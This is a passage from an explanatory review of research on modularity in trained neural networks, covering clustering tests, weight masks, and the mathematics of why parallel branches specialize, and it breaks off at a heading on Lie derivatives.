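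*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a depthwise filter's layer matters. The researchers trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise filters into a new network and kept them fixed while training the rest on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned all its own filters. When they shuffled the copied filters across layers, accuracy fell only to 86.2%. At least in this network, the other weights can learn to make up for most of what each layer's characteristic mixture of shapes contributes. Nobody has reported a comparable experiment on banded layers.

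## Tests for modules in trained networks, 2020 to 2025

Researchers first noticed specialized branches and weight bands by eye. From 2020, several teams looked for larger structures using algorithms that divided a trained network into groups of units, called modules. They then checked whether the division was better than chance.

The word "modular" has two meanings in this research. A network has structural modularity if its connections are dense or strong within groups of units and sparse or weak between them. It has functional modularity if different groups can be disrupted separately, with separate effects on behaviour. Much of the research is about whether structural modularity is evidence of functional modularity.

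### Networks as graphs

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan and colleagues studied small multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Each edge's strength is the absolute value of its weight, as in the singular value test for hidden branches.

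They scored a division of the graph into clusters X₁ to X_k by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the strengths of the edges at each neuron in the cluster, so an edge with both ends inside the cluster counts twice. Each term of n-cut is therefore the share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters, and n-cut divided by k is the average share. This average is zero if the clusters are disconnected from each other.

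An invented network has six neurons in three layers, with one of type a and one of type b in each layer. Weights between neurons of the same type have strength 3, and weights between different types have strength 1.

| Neuron | Strength to its own type | Strength to the other type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| a₂ | 3 + 3 | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| a₃ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All of type a | 12 | 4 | 16 |

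The numbers for type b are the same, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5, and a quarter of each cluster's connection strength is in connections to the other cluster. If every weight had a strength of 2, the same division would have an n-cut of 1.

A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one:

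1. Put the edge strengths in a table A and each neuron's total strength on the diagonal of a table D, then compute L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
3. Use these k numbers as each neuron's coordinates, and group neurons that are close together.

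In the six-neuron example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it gives no information about groups. The second is 1 for every neuron of type a and −1 for every neuron of type b, so the method recovers the two types.

### Comparisons with random networks

An algorithm of this kind returns clusters for any graph, including a random one, so the n-cut is hard to interpret without a comparison. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In a second phase of training, they pruned each network by removing its weakest weights until 90% of all its weights were gone. They then divided each network into four clusters.

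The researchers trained ten networks of each type, some with dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training. They then made 320 shuffled versions of each network by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer. A shuffled network has the same weights as the original but loses any organization that training produced.

| Images | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles |
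|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, but the CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were not. Five of those ten were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Their low test accuracy, about 42%, doesn't explain the result, because the CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were no more accurate. The researchers had expected that dropout might reduce clustering by encouraging neurons to rely on many inputs, and they did not explain why it increased clustering instead.

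They also tested whether training increases clustering regardless of what a network learns. Networks trained on random pixels with random labels learned nothing, and after pruning they were about as clusterable as their shuffled versions. With fewer random images, networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten became more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. So clustering seems to result from learning, even when the labels are random, which makes it doubtful that clusters correspond to natural parts of a task.

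### Small differences

A network can score far better than its shuffles and still be almost undivided. A shuffled network's n-cut is a sum over many thousands of weights, so random variations largely cancel out and all the shuffles have nearly the same score. Even a small difference from them can therefore amount to many standard deviations. For MNIST with dropout, the trained networks' n-cuts were about ten standard deviations below those of the shuffles. But dividing the n-cuts by four shows that 46% of a typical cluster's connection strength left the cluster, compared with 51% in the shuffles.

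Filan and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were still "rather monolithic". Networks with random starting weights had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, which means that about 60% of connection strength left each cluster. In the shuffled networks, the figure was about 50%, so much of the improvement over random starting weights did not come from how training arranged the weights that survived pruning.

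The layers themselves may also lower the score, because a cluster made of two whole neighbouring layers contains all the weights between them. Such a cluster does not usefully separate one part of the computation from another.

Filan and colleagues replaced this paper with *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which reached the similar conclusion that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialized ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The title does not use the word "modular", which is sensible because an n-cut measures only connections.

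### Testing what clusters do

The 2020 paper included a first test of function. The researchers divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters and silenced the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer. Silencing some of these parts lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than silencing any of 100 random groups of the same size. Many other parts were very small or had little effect.

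In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the test to larger image classifiers, including VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They clustered neurons in two ways, by the weights between them and by how closely their activations rose and fell together. They again split the clusters by layer and compared each part with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

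The researchers measured the importance and coherence of clusters of neurons. A cluster is important if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing a random group does, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. To measure coherence, they used feature visualization to create an image that excited the whole cluster as strongly as possible, since a single image should excite related neurons more easily than unrelated ones.

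In VGG-16, both the number of highly important clusters and the average importance of clusters were above chance. In ResNet18, unusually many clusters were highly important, but the typical cluster was no more important than a random group. Clustering can therefore identify some groups worth examining, even if it does not divide the whole network into meaningful parts.

The clusters were also more coherent than random groups in most of the networks, though often only slightly. In VGG-16, the best image excited a cluster roughly 9 to 15% more strongly than a random group. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the difference was about a factor of two, but only when the researchers clustered neurons by their activations. That result is partly circular, because neurons that tend to be active together on photographs are probably easy to excite with one image. Clusters based on weights avoid this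 problem, but in the CIFAR-10 network they showed little or no advantage on average.

Hod and colleagues found almost no evidence that clusters specialize in particular image categories. In VGG-16, removing a cluster affected the categories more evenly than removing a random group of neurons did. They concluded that clusters carry out coherent subtasks that are not specific to a category, but their method could not identify the subtasks. They recommended the method as a way to screen for groups of neurons worth studying.

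### Learning which weights a task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules by function instead of by connections. They argued against looking for groups of neurons, because two tasks can pass through the same neuron while using different weights. They compared neurons to wires and said that the weights do the computation.

Their method finds the weights that a trained network needs for one subtask. The weights w stay fixed, and the program learns a mask m of zeros and ones:

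w′ᵢ = mᵢ · wᵢ

Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. The program trains these chances only on examples of the subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights, so it gradually removes weights that are unnecessary for the subtask. The researchers then test the remaining weights on other subtasks. They also invert the mask, removing the weights it had kept, to see what the rest of the network can still do.

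According to Csordás and colleagues, a well-organized network should use different weights for different functions (specialization) and the same weights whenever it performs the same function (reuse). They found specialization but generally not reuse.

One test of specialization used networks trained to either add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in the layers between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which accounts for part of the low overlap.

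To test whether networks reuse what they learn, researchers trained them to calculate two sums modulo 100, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each. Both an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learned addition twice instead of learning it once and reusing it. When the researchers kept only the weights needed for the first sum, the feedforward network still got every first sum right but only 1% of the second, the same as random guessing. When they removed those weights and kept the rest, it got 94% of the second sums right and 20% of the first. The LSTM separated the sums even more cleanly, getting 100% of the second right and 2% of the first.

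The researchers suggest that reuse is difficult because a network would have to route different inputs to the same weights and then send the results to different places. Ordinary networks have no separate routing mechanism, so the same weights have to both move and transform the data. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks were.

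The lack of reuse may also limit how well networks generalize. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then trained masks on a restricted set of commands, for example one that included "jump" alone but never in combination. The remaining weights performed much worse on the missing combinations, which the full network had learned. They took this as evidence that the networks relied on patterns specific to certain combinations. But the penalty favors removing every weight that is unnecessary for the restricted set, so the mask could have removed parts of a general solution and left a narrower one.

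A successful mask does not prove that the trained network used the selected weights as a unit, because training a mask is itself a kind of learning. It can find masks that make even a randomly initialized network perform well. Inverting the mask gives stronger evidence, because it shows what the network loses without those weights.

Csordás and colleagues also found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that were needed for only one category. When they removed the weights for aeroplanes, the network often mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. This can be compatible with Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters are not specific to categories, because weights for one category can be scattered across many clusters. Csordás and colleagues trained masks to find the weights for a chosen category, whereas Hod and colleagues found clusters from connections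 or correlations alone.

### Two modules and two digits

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested the link between structure and function more directly by building networks with a known degree of structural modularity. They published a first version of the work as a preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), and a longer version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), in *Nature Communications*.

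Each network in the preprint had two modules of 100 neurons. Every neuron was connected to all the neurons in its module, and the researchers varied the number of connections between modules. Each module saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise.

The task was designed to make specialization easy. With the digits 4 and 7, for example, one module can recognize the 4 and the other the 7. Each then only has to send the other a single bit indicating whether its digit is odd or even.

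The researchers measured structural modularity with Q, a standard measure from network science. Q is the share of connections that lie within modules, minus the share one would expect if the connections were placed at random:

Q = (1/M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

M is the number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron i connects to neuron j, and Pᵢⱼ is the chance of that connection in a randomized network in which each neuron keeps its number of connections. δ is 1 if both neurons are in the same module and 0 otherwise.

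The formula becomes simple for two equal modules. If each has N neurons and a fraction p of the possible connections between them exist, there are 2N² connections within modules and 2pN² between them. The share within modules is 1/(1 + p), and the share expected by chance is one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The highest possible value is therefore 0.5, for two modules with no connections between them.

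| p | Connections in each direction | Share of connections within modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99.99% | 0.4999 |

Functional specialization has no agreed measure, so Béna and Goodman used three. In the bottleneck test, they passed each module's output through a layer of five neurons, retrained the connections after that layer to identify one of the digits, and recorded the accuracy. In the weight-mask test, they found the 5% of the network's weights most useful for identifying a digit and counted how many were in each module. In the correlation test, they measured how similar a module's activations remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

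Each test gave a module one score for its own digit and one for the other module's digit. The researchers combined them as

specialization = (own − other) / (own + other)

A module that handles only its own digit scores 1, and one that handles both equally scores 0.

Specialization on the bottleneck and correlation tests began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 100 connections in each direction. On the mask test it rose from the start, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, which would normally count as highly modular, could have almost no functional specialization on any of the three tests.

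### Changes in the journal version

The later version supports the main result but does not repeat the threshold of 0.49. In its main experiment, where each module had 25 neurons, specialization was weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply near the maximum. Béna and Goodman also changed the measures. Instead of using weight masks, they tested how much worse the network became at identifying each digit when they silenced one module. They replaced the bottleneck test by training a separate network to identify the digits from a module's activations. All three measures now followed a similar curve.

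The modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, since one digit then provided information about the other. They specialized more when they received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set. When both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both digits alone.

Specialization also changed while a network processed a single input. It dropped as soon as the modules began exchanging information over many connections. If only one digit was visible at first, both modules specialized in that digit, and the second module switched when its own digit appeared. Whether a module counts as specialized can therefore depend on when one measures it.

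A low score does not always mean the modules share the same work. If one module recognizes its digit and sends the answer to the other, the second module's activations contain information about both digits, so it looks less specialized even though it recognized only one. Béna and Goodman describe a similar case, in which one module made all the decisions and the other supplied context, and note that this is arguably a form of specialization that their measures miss.

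### What the wiring reveals

These experiments show that wiring limits what modules can do separately but does not determine it. Two groups of neurons with no path between them cannot influence each other. A few connections are enough to let them, because each one carries a number rather than a single yes or no, and the network can use it repeatedly. In Béna and Goodman's task, 100 connections could carry far more than the one bit the modules needed to exchange.

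For two equal modules, Q equals one half minus the share of connections that leave a module, so a Q of 0.49 means that only 1% leave. In Filan and colleagues' trained networks, 43 to 52% of the connection strength left a typical cluster. The comparison is rough, since those networks had four clusters and a different design, but it suggests that the clusters were far too connected to each other for their wiring alone to imply separate functions. The fully separate branches in AlexNet's first two layers are better candidates for modules whose wiring does imply this.

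It is also unsafe to conclude from a network's n-cut that it doesn't keep functions separate. Csordás and colleagues' networks kept two sums almost entirely separate, although no one had divided the networks into modules. A single n-cut for the whole network might not have revealed this, especially if the two sums passed through the same neurons.

### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training does not produce clean modules, researchers can try to encourage them. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) took inspiration from the brain, where long connections use more resources. They gave each neuron a position in space, penalized weights more heavily between neurons that were further apart, and swapped neurons during training to shorten the connections. This produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks.

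In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied spectral clustering to existing models and found the clusters highly entangled. They then added a "clusterability loss" to training, which penalizes connections between clusters. In the original abstract, they reported that the trained models learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits. In a revised abstract that also covers the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, they still report smaller circuits but say that the clusters do not show more task specialization. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's result and extends it to much larger models.

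Smaller circuits may be useful for interpretability even if each cluster handles several tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues sought smaller circuits without dividing the network into clusters. They trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing the few units in a circuit severely impaired performance on its task, so the model depended on them.

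Sparser models are less capable for their size, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, unlike those of an ordinary language model. But a network with small circuits and interpretable weights is not necessarily modular, because circuits for different tasks can still overlap.

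## Why branches specialize, 2022 to 2026

Sparse wiring lets parts of a network work separately, but it does not explain why they learn different features. In 2021 Voss and colleagues suggested that a feedback loop during training amplifies small random differences between branches, but they gave no equations. From 2022, several groups worked out the mathematics, mostly for networks simple enough to analyse exactly.

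In this research, "specialization" refers to two outcomes. A feature may end up in a single branch when several branches could have shared it, or whole kinds of features may split consistently between branches, as colour and edges did in AlexNet. The theories mainly explain why a feature concentrates in one branch, and explain less about which kinds of features separate from each other.

### A shared error and silent branches

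In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Jonathan Brokman and Guy Gilboa studied networks that add up the outputs of M branches:

f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

All the branches have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights. Let y be the correct output for x, and let the loss be ½(f(x) − y)². For a weight w in branch k, the gradient is then a product of two factors:

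∂loss/∂w = (f(x) − y) · ∂v_k(x)/∂w

The first factor, which Brokman and Gilboa call collaborative, is the whole network's error and is the same for every branch. The second, which they call distributive, measures how strongly the branch's own output depends on w.

If the correct output is 1 and two branches contribute 0.9 and 0.1, the total is correct, so the shared error is zero and neither branch changes. Contributions of 1 and 0 would be just as stable. A branch that contributes nothing to an example therefore gets no correction from that example once the other branches produce the correct output.

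Brokman and Gilboa call a branch silent if its response is less than 10% as strong as that of the strongest branch. They first looked for silent branches in small networks with one neuron per branch and four training examples. As they added branches, the number of active ones stayed almost constant, so nearly all the added branches were silent. One network with 20 branches had only three active ones. The silent branches may still have helped during training, since in a similar task the share of successful runs rose with the number of branches and reached about 100% at ten.

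They then trained 16 small residual networks, each with about 80,000 weights, as branches of one CIFAR-10 classifier. Some branches contributed heavily to particular categories, while others contributed almost nothing. Branches also specialized within categories. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about pictures of the whole animal. These descriptions rest mainly on the 2% of images that each branch classified most confidently, so they may not hold for its weaker responses.

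The researchers also calculated part of the network's Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. For the first-layer weights of the 16 branches, the entries were close to zero unless both weights belonged to the same branch. Small changes in one branch therefore hardly affected what the others were learning.

Brokman and Gilboa conjecture that this happens because, for most examples, a branch's output barely depends on most of its weights. They assume that by the end of training the gradient is near zero for each example separately, even though the network does not fit most examples perfectly. This is a strong assumption, because ordinary training only has to make the average gradient small.

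The two-factor gradient explains why a silent branch can stay silent, but not why one branch falls behind, because an equal division between branches would also bring the error to zero.

### How a small head start grows

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) explained why branches specialize in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear step such as ReLU. These networks can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have, but their learning is still complicated because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

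The networks had parallel pathways that received the same input and added their outputs together. Singular value decomposition splits the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into patterns called modes, which serve as the features in this theory. Each mode has a strength s, and training is complete when the pathways' contributions to every mode add up to its s.

The calculation is shortest in the version that Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, use, where all L layers of a pathway start with the same strength for a given mode. If that strength is a₁ in the first pathway and a₂ in the second, the pathways contribute a₁ᴸ and a₂ᴸ. With very small training steps, the strengths change at these rates:

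da₁/dt = (s − a₁ᴸ − a₂ᴸ) · a₁ᴸ⁻¹
da₂/dt = (s − a₁ᴸ − a₂ᴸ) · a₂ᴸ⁻¹

The bracket is the shared error again, and the last factor belongs to the pathway alone. Dividing one equation by the other removes the error:

da₁/da₂ = (a₁/a₂)ᴸ⁻¹

If a₁ is 10% larger than a₂ and L is 2, a₁ also grows 10% faster, so the ratio between them stays the same. If L is 3, a₁ grows 21% faster and its lead widens. For any L above 2, solving the equation shows that this difference stays constant throughout training:

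1/a₂ᴸ⁻² − 1/a₁ᴸ⁻² = constant

The table shows the result for a target strength of 1 when the pathways start with a₁ = 0.11 and a₂ = 0.10.

| Layers of weights (L) | What stays constant | Final share of pathway 1 | Final share of pathway 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ − a₂ | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | a₁ / a₂ | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ | 87% | 13% |
| 4 | 1/a₂² − 1/a₁² | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The same 10% lead has a larger effect if both pathways start closer to zero. With three layers and starting strengths of 0.011 and 0.010, the first pathway ends up with 99.9% of the feature.

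L counts every layer of weights in a pathway, including the weights that carry its output to the point where the pathways rejoin. AlexNet's two halves have a depth of 3, since each has two convolutional layers before the third layer reads from both. InceptionV1's 1×1 branches have a depth of 2, which in the linear model would preserve a head start without enlarging it.

Shi and colleagues started from random weights instead of equal layers. They found that infinitely wide pathways would share every feature evenly, because the random differences between them would average out. In finite-width networks, small differences remain, and depth amplifies them.

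They tested this on eight items whose 15 properties formed a family tree: one property common to all eight, two that each covered half of them, four that each covered a pair, and one unique to each item. Each of the two pathways had 1,000 units per layer. With two layers of weights, the pathways shared the features roughly evenly. With three or four layers, the division was uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest features was mostly in one pathway. Networks with ReLU or tanh, a smooth function that limits activations to between −1 and 1, followed the same general trend.

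Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, tested how much a head start matters by temporarily stopping one of two pathways from learning. Each pathway had four layers of weights. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 passes through the data, the other learned all the features. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late made almost no difference.

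In another run, the researchers blocked pathway B for the first 200 passes and permanently removed pathway A's ability to represent one feature. Pathway B then learned that feature and no others. They modelled this on a 1972 vision experiment by Guillery, who covered one eye early in development and damaged part of the other eye's retina. The covered eye still learned to use the information that the damaged part could not supply.

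After the late block, Kleinman and colleagues' two pathways ended up with equal shares of every feature, although Shi and colleagues had found unequal shares at the same depth. The two groups set up their networks differently. Depth can enlarge an initial difference between pathways but cannot create one, so a likely reason for the different results is that Kleinman and colleagues' pathways started out more nearly equal.

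### Why shared pathways learn faster

In these linear models, each feature develops independently of the others. The feedback loop proposed in 2021 had a further step, in which early filters that detect colour well make colour more useful to other late neurons. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed something close to this step.

Researchers added gates to deep linear networks. Each gate switches part of the network on or off for each input, much as ReLU does, which lets the network solve problems that a purely linear one cannot. The researchers set the gates by hand, which kept the mathematics tractable but left open how a network would learn them.

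In the main task, a network received one of M types of input and had to produce one of M types of output, giving M² combinations. It could use a separate hidden pathway for each combination or send several through the same one. If P combinations share a pathway, its hidden layer learns at a rate proportional to P and its outer layers at a rate proportional to √P, other things being equal. With ten input types and ten output types, a hidden layer that serves all 100 combinations learns 100 times as fast as one that serves a single combination, because every combination contributes to its gradient.

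Saxe and colleagues describe training as a race in which the pathway with the most shared structure learns first and leaves little error for the others to correct. In their simulations, shared pathways reliably dominated once the training data covered about 40% of the combinations, and the network could then handle combinations it had never seen. They found a similar threshold with transformed handwritten digits and photographs.

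This result supports the idea that early filters develop faster when many later neurons use them. But it concerns tasks that share a pathway, and the researchers did not study whether colour features gather in one branch of an image classifier. A preference for sharing could also, by itself, lead one branch to end up with all the features.

### Starting weights

The size of the starting weights also matters. When Saxe and colleagues made them large, their networks fit the training data without errors while barely changing their random internal features. No shared pathway formed, and the networks failed on new combinations.

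Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, showed that the balance between layers also affects specialization. They studied a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output, and treated each neuron as a pathway. They counted the network as specialized if one neuron learned the whole task while the other stayed inactive.

Let h be a neuron's output weight and |w|² the sum of its squared input weights. The imbalance between them,

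λ = h² − |w|²

stays constant if the training steps are small. For inputs with standardized variance, the speed at which the neuron learns a feature of strength s depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²)

With s = 1, k is 2 for a balanced neuron and about 3.6 for one with an imbalance of 3. The more imbalanced neuron can therefore finish learning before the other has properly begun. As it reduces the error, it slows the other neuron's learning. Increasing the slower neuron's imbalance makes specialization less likely.

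This happens in a network with only two layers of weights. The two-layer network in the earlier table only preserved one pathway's head start, because the layers in both pathways were perfectly balanced. Depth is therefore one of several causes of concentration.

Jarvis and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks to imitate a fixed network. Goldt and colleagues had reported in 2019 that, in this setup, networks with sigmoidal (S-shaped) activation functions specialize and networks with ReLU do not. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that made a ReLU network specialize and others that kept a sigmoidal network from specializing. Specialization depended most on how unequal the neurons' output weights were at the start.

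In a more realistic test, they trained an autoencoder on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Making the starting weights smaller in the encoder's early layers and larger in its final layer helped separate properties of the pictures into different units and had little effect on how well the network reconstructed the pictures. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. Most of their experiments used random inputs and concerned single neurons, so they do not show how large the effect would be in the branches of an image classifier. The results do suggest that comparisons of specialization between architectures need to control for the starting weights.

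### Large steps and shared features

The equations that describe how a branch's head start grows assume infinitely small training steps. Real training uses larger steps, and Kim and Lee showed that these can push a network back towards sharing between branches.

Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a valley. Sharpness, written λ here (not the λ of the previous subsection), is the valley's curvature in its steepest direction. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom in that direction by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is greater than 2, every step lands further away on the opposite side, so training cannot settle there.

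For one feature in the linear model, let σ_h be the contribution of pathway h, so that σ_h = a_hᴸ. Changing the strength of any one of its L layers changes the output at a rate of a_hᴸ⁻¹. At a minimum, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of these rates over all layers and pathways:

λ = L · Σ σ_h^(2 − 2/L)

The pathways' contributions must add up to s. With more than two layers (L > 2), the exponent is greater than 1, so the sharpness λ is largest when one pathway carries the whole feature and smallest when all H pathways contribute equally. Equal sharing multiplies the single-pathway sharpness by H^(2/L − 1). With two layers, the exponent is 1, and λ is the same however the feature is divided among the pathways.

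For three layers, two pathways and a target of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Shares of the two pathways | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 90% and 10% | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| 75% and 25% | 2.52 | 0.79 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.38 | 0.84 |

A step size between 0.67 and 0.84 therefore rules out the single-pathway solution but not the shared one.

Training with such a step size has two phases. At first the contributions are small and the landscape is flat, so the network behaves as it would with tiny steps and the leading pathway takes over the feature. As that pathway approaches the target, the sharpness rises above the stable limit of 2/η. The output then swings above and below the target, and these swings gradually shift the feature towards the weaker pathway until the sharpness falls back to the limit. At a step size of 0.79, for instance,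 the pathways would end up with about 75% and 25% of the feature.

A small calculation shows why the swings have this effect. Take two three-layer pathways with layer strengths of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose the output is first too high and then too low by the same amount, and that the step size times the error is 0.1. The first step subtracts 0.1a² from each strength, and the second adds 0.1a² using the new value of a:

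0.9 → 0.819 → 0.886
0.5 → 0.475 → 0.498

The stronger pathway has lost 1.5% of its strength and the weaker one 0.5%. The quantity 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ has fallen from 0.889 to 0.881, whereas tiny steps would have kept it constant. Repeated swings reduce this difference further, while the network's ordinary error correction keeps the total near the target.

In this example, the step size also has an upper limit of 0.84, above which even the equally shared solution is unstable. Much larger steps could drive the leading pathway's strength below zero during the first phase, before sharing begins. Kim and Lee calculated a limit that prevents this. It is about 1.22 here and rises with depth relative to the single-pathway limit.

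The same step size can affect features in one network differently. In the three-layer example, a feature with a target of 0.5 instead of 1 has a single-pathway sharpness of 1.19 and can stay in one pathway at any step size up to 1.68. At a step size of 0.8, the network would therefore spread the stronger feature over both pathways and leave the weaker one in a single pathway.

Kim and Lee also simulated pathways with different numbers of layers. With tiny steps, the shallower pathway learned faster and took over the feature, even when both pathways started with the same overall strength. Larger steps moved part of the feature into the deeper pathway, although with unequal depths the flattest solution is no longer an equal split.

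To test the effect outside linear networks, they trained a small two-pathway network with three layers of weights and tanh activations. With a small step size, the strongest feature ended up mostly in one pathway, while a step size near the linear model's upper limit split it nearly equally between the two. These tanh networks usually needed slightly larger steps than linear ones to reach a fully equal split.

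The sharpness formula is exact for networks with aligned features and balanced layers. The proof that swings restore sharing applies only near the equally shared solution and assumes that the sharpness stays close to the stable limit. Kim and Lee did not prove that every network that starts to specialize will reach this region, although the networks in their simulations did.

AlexNet's halves specialized in every run that Krizhevsky and colleagues described, and InceptionV1's branches specialized too. Kim and Lee's result is compatible with this. The two networks' training steps may have been too small to destabilize the features concerned. The linear theory may also be a poor guide to networks that classify photographs and learn from small random batches, whereas Kim and Lee's calculation uses the full dataset at every step.

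### Colour, edges and curves

Shi and colleagues mention that AlexNet fits their theory, which explains why a feature might end up in only one half of the network and why the halves can swap roles between runs. The theory does not explain why colour features stay together.

In Shi and colleagues' simulations, the random start determined which pathway each feature ended up in. They point out that separate features can end up in the same pathway. If colour consisted of ten independent features, each equally likely to go to either half, all ten would end up together in about one run in 512. The consistent division in AlexNet therefore requires something that links colour features to one another, or makes them compete with edge features for space in the same half.

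Saxe and colleagues' result suggests one possible link. If many later neurons need colour information, a shared set of early colour filters should develop faster than a separate set in each half. This would fit Voss and colleagues' finding that colour filters in an undivided network already tend to connect to different later neurons than black-and-white filters do. None of the linear models has convolutional filters, so they cannot be used to test this directly.

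The design of the branches can also determine how they divide tasks. In *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, the convolutional and fully connected branches kept their separate tasks even when the researchers made one task count for much more than the other. When they trained the network on only one of these tasks, it used the better-suited branch and left the other unused, like Brokman and Gilboa's silent branches.

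Design may therefore help explain the curve features in InceptionV1's 5×5 branch, but not the division between AlexNet's two halves, which have the same design. AlexNet also had no separate colour task, unlike Li and Deza's network.

Brokman and Gilboa provide some evidence that identical branches can separate colour even without such a task. They trained an image generator with nine branches and added the branches' outputs to make each picture. Different branches produced hue, texture and two kinds of lighting for faces, and colour patterns, fur textures, whiskers and other details for animals. In the main version, each branch received the input through a different filter, which could have encouraged the division. When all the branches received the same image, the divisions were similar but lower in quality.

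In their CIFAR-10 classifier, by contrast, the branches divided most clearly by category and by whether an image showed a close-up or a whole animal. Each branch was a complete small classifier, while AlexNet's halves rejoin after two layers, when the features are still simple, such as edges and colours. The depth at which branches rejoin may therefore affect how they specialize.

The training images probably also affect how branches specialize. Petrov and colleagues rotated the training photographs and showed that weight bands depend on them. A similar test for branches would be to train AlexNet many times on photographs with weakened or scrambled colours and check whether its two halves still separate colour from edges.

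## Learned symmetry measured and explained, 2022 to 2026

Olah and colleagues inspected neurons by hand, so they could not tell how symmetric a typical layer was, or whether one network had learned more symmetry than another. From 2022, other researchers built automatic measures of symmetry and applied them to hundreds of networks. In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network that is symmetric as a whole must have symmetric layers.

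### The Lie derivative

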